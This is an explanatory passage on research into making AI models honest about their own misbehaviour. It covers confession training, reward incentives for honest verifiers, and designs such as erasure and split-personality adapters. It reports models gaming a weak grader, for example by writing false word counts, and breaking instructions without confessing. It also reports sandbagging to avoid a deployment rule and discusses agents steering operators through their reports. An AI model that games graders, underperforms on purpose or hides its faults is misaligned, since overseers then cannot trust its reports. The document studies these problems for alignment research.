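OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and evaluated it on tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. The share of misbehaviour left unconfessed would be higher, at about 9% if the model misbehaved half the time. According to OpenAI, most of these failures to confess came from genuine confusion.

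In another experiment, the developers used a weak grader for both the answers and the confessions. The model had to write text with a set number of words in each sentence, and the grader was bad at counting. The model learned to print the required number after each sentence, whether or not the count was correct. In one letter, it put "(12)" after a sentence of eleven words. The weak grader became worse at spotting failures, but the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly 100% of its failures.

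*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the same weak grader might produce cheating in a model's answer and honesty in its confession. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task and a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Cheating then earns more reward on average. In its confession, a false denial might also fool the grader half the time. But the model can easily point to the trick it used, and if the grader accepts this evidence more than half the time, admitting the trick earns more than denying it.

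This argument is strongest for crude cheating. If the grader would accept a false claim of good behaviour 99% of the time but understand a complicated admission only 90% of the time, the false claim earns more reward on average. Confession training may therefore be least effective for subtle misbehaviour, which is also the hardest for people to find in other ways.

Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say clearly that it had broken an instruction. Confessions seemed to get worse on a test of sandbagging (deliberately performing badly). In most of the apparent misses, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to avoid a rule against deploying high-scoring models. In many tests of what had influenced an answer, a monitor that read confessions did worse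 than one that read the model's written reasoning. These results come from OpenAI staff, so they are not an independent check.

Other experiments test parts of the idea without using confessions. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained models to judge whether a program was correct. A verdict of "correct" earned a fixed reward b without being checked. A verdict of "buggy" earned r, but only if the model supplied an input on which the program really failed. If the model finds such an input with probability p, honesty about faulty programs should earn more on average when pr is greater than b. One model started with a p of 0.735, so r had to be at least 1.36 times b.

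Bottman and Oblomkov tested this prediction in seven conditions covering logic problems, code and school mathematics. Honesty had not collapsed by the end of any run that started with pr above b, but it did collapse in most runs well below that threshold. Higher rewards for finding faults weren't always better. When pr was three times b, two code models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct. A reward for confessions could have a similar effect if it was too large for admitting faults and too small for accurately reporting that there were none.

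Leaving honesty unrewarded is also risky. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, took a small language model that already admitted some of its failures and trained it 20 times on arithmetic puzzles, rewarding only correct solutions. The share of puzzles it solved varied from 34% to 49% between runs, but the share of failures it admitted varied from 26% to 90%. Even changing how the computer grouped its calculations, which altered only the rounding errors, moved the admission rate between 19% and 85%. Explicitly rewarding honest reports might prevent this drift, though Feng and colleagues did not test that.

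Even with separate rewards, the same network produces both the answer and the confession. *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that training the confession could therefore make the model worse at its task. It proposes putting the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the model does its main work, so that training the adapter cannot change the main model's behaviour.

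Unlike a confession, which describes something that has already happened, an expected utility is a forecast. Developers could train a model to report its expected utility by grading the report with the quadratic score and keeping that grade separate from the task reward. If nobody acted on the reports during training, this would closely resemble erasure. But after release, an agent that pursued u would still have a stake in how operators responded to its reports.

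The table compares the four designs with erasure.

| Design | What earns the reward | Incentive or opportunity removed | What operators need | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | Accuracy when nobody reads the report | Influencing readers | A random eraser the agent can't affect | The report describes a world in which it went missing |
| Compensation | Accuracy, minus the expert's stake in the decision | Steering the decision | The expert's stake in each decision | It fails if the decision changes the quantity being forecast |
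| Competition | Being more accurate than rivals | Steering towards predictable outcomes | A detailed list of possible actions | A better-informed predictor can still gain by steering |
| Short list of answers | Any reward the users choose | Sending a dangerous message | A list of harmless answers | A harmless answer can bring about its own success |
| Separate reward | Honesty of the self-report | Hiding faults to protect the task reward | A grader that can recognise an honest report | The grader may miss subtle faults, and people act on reports after release |
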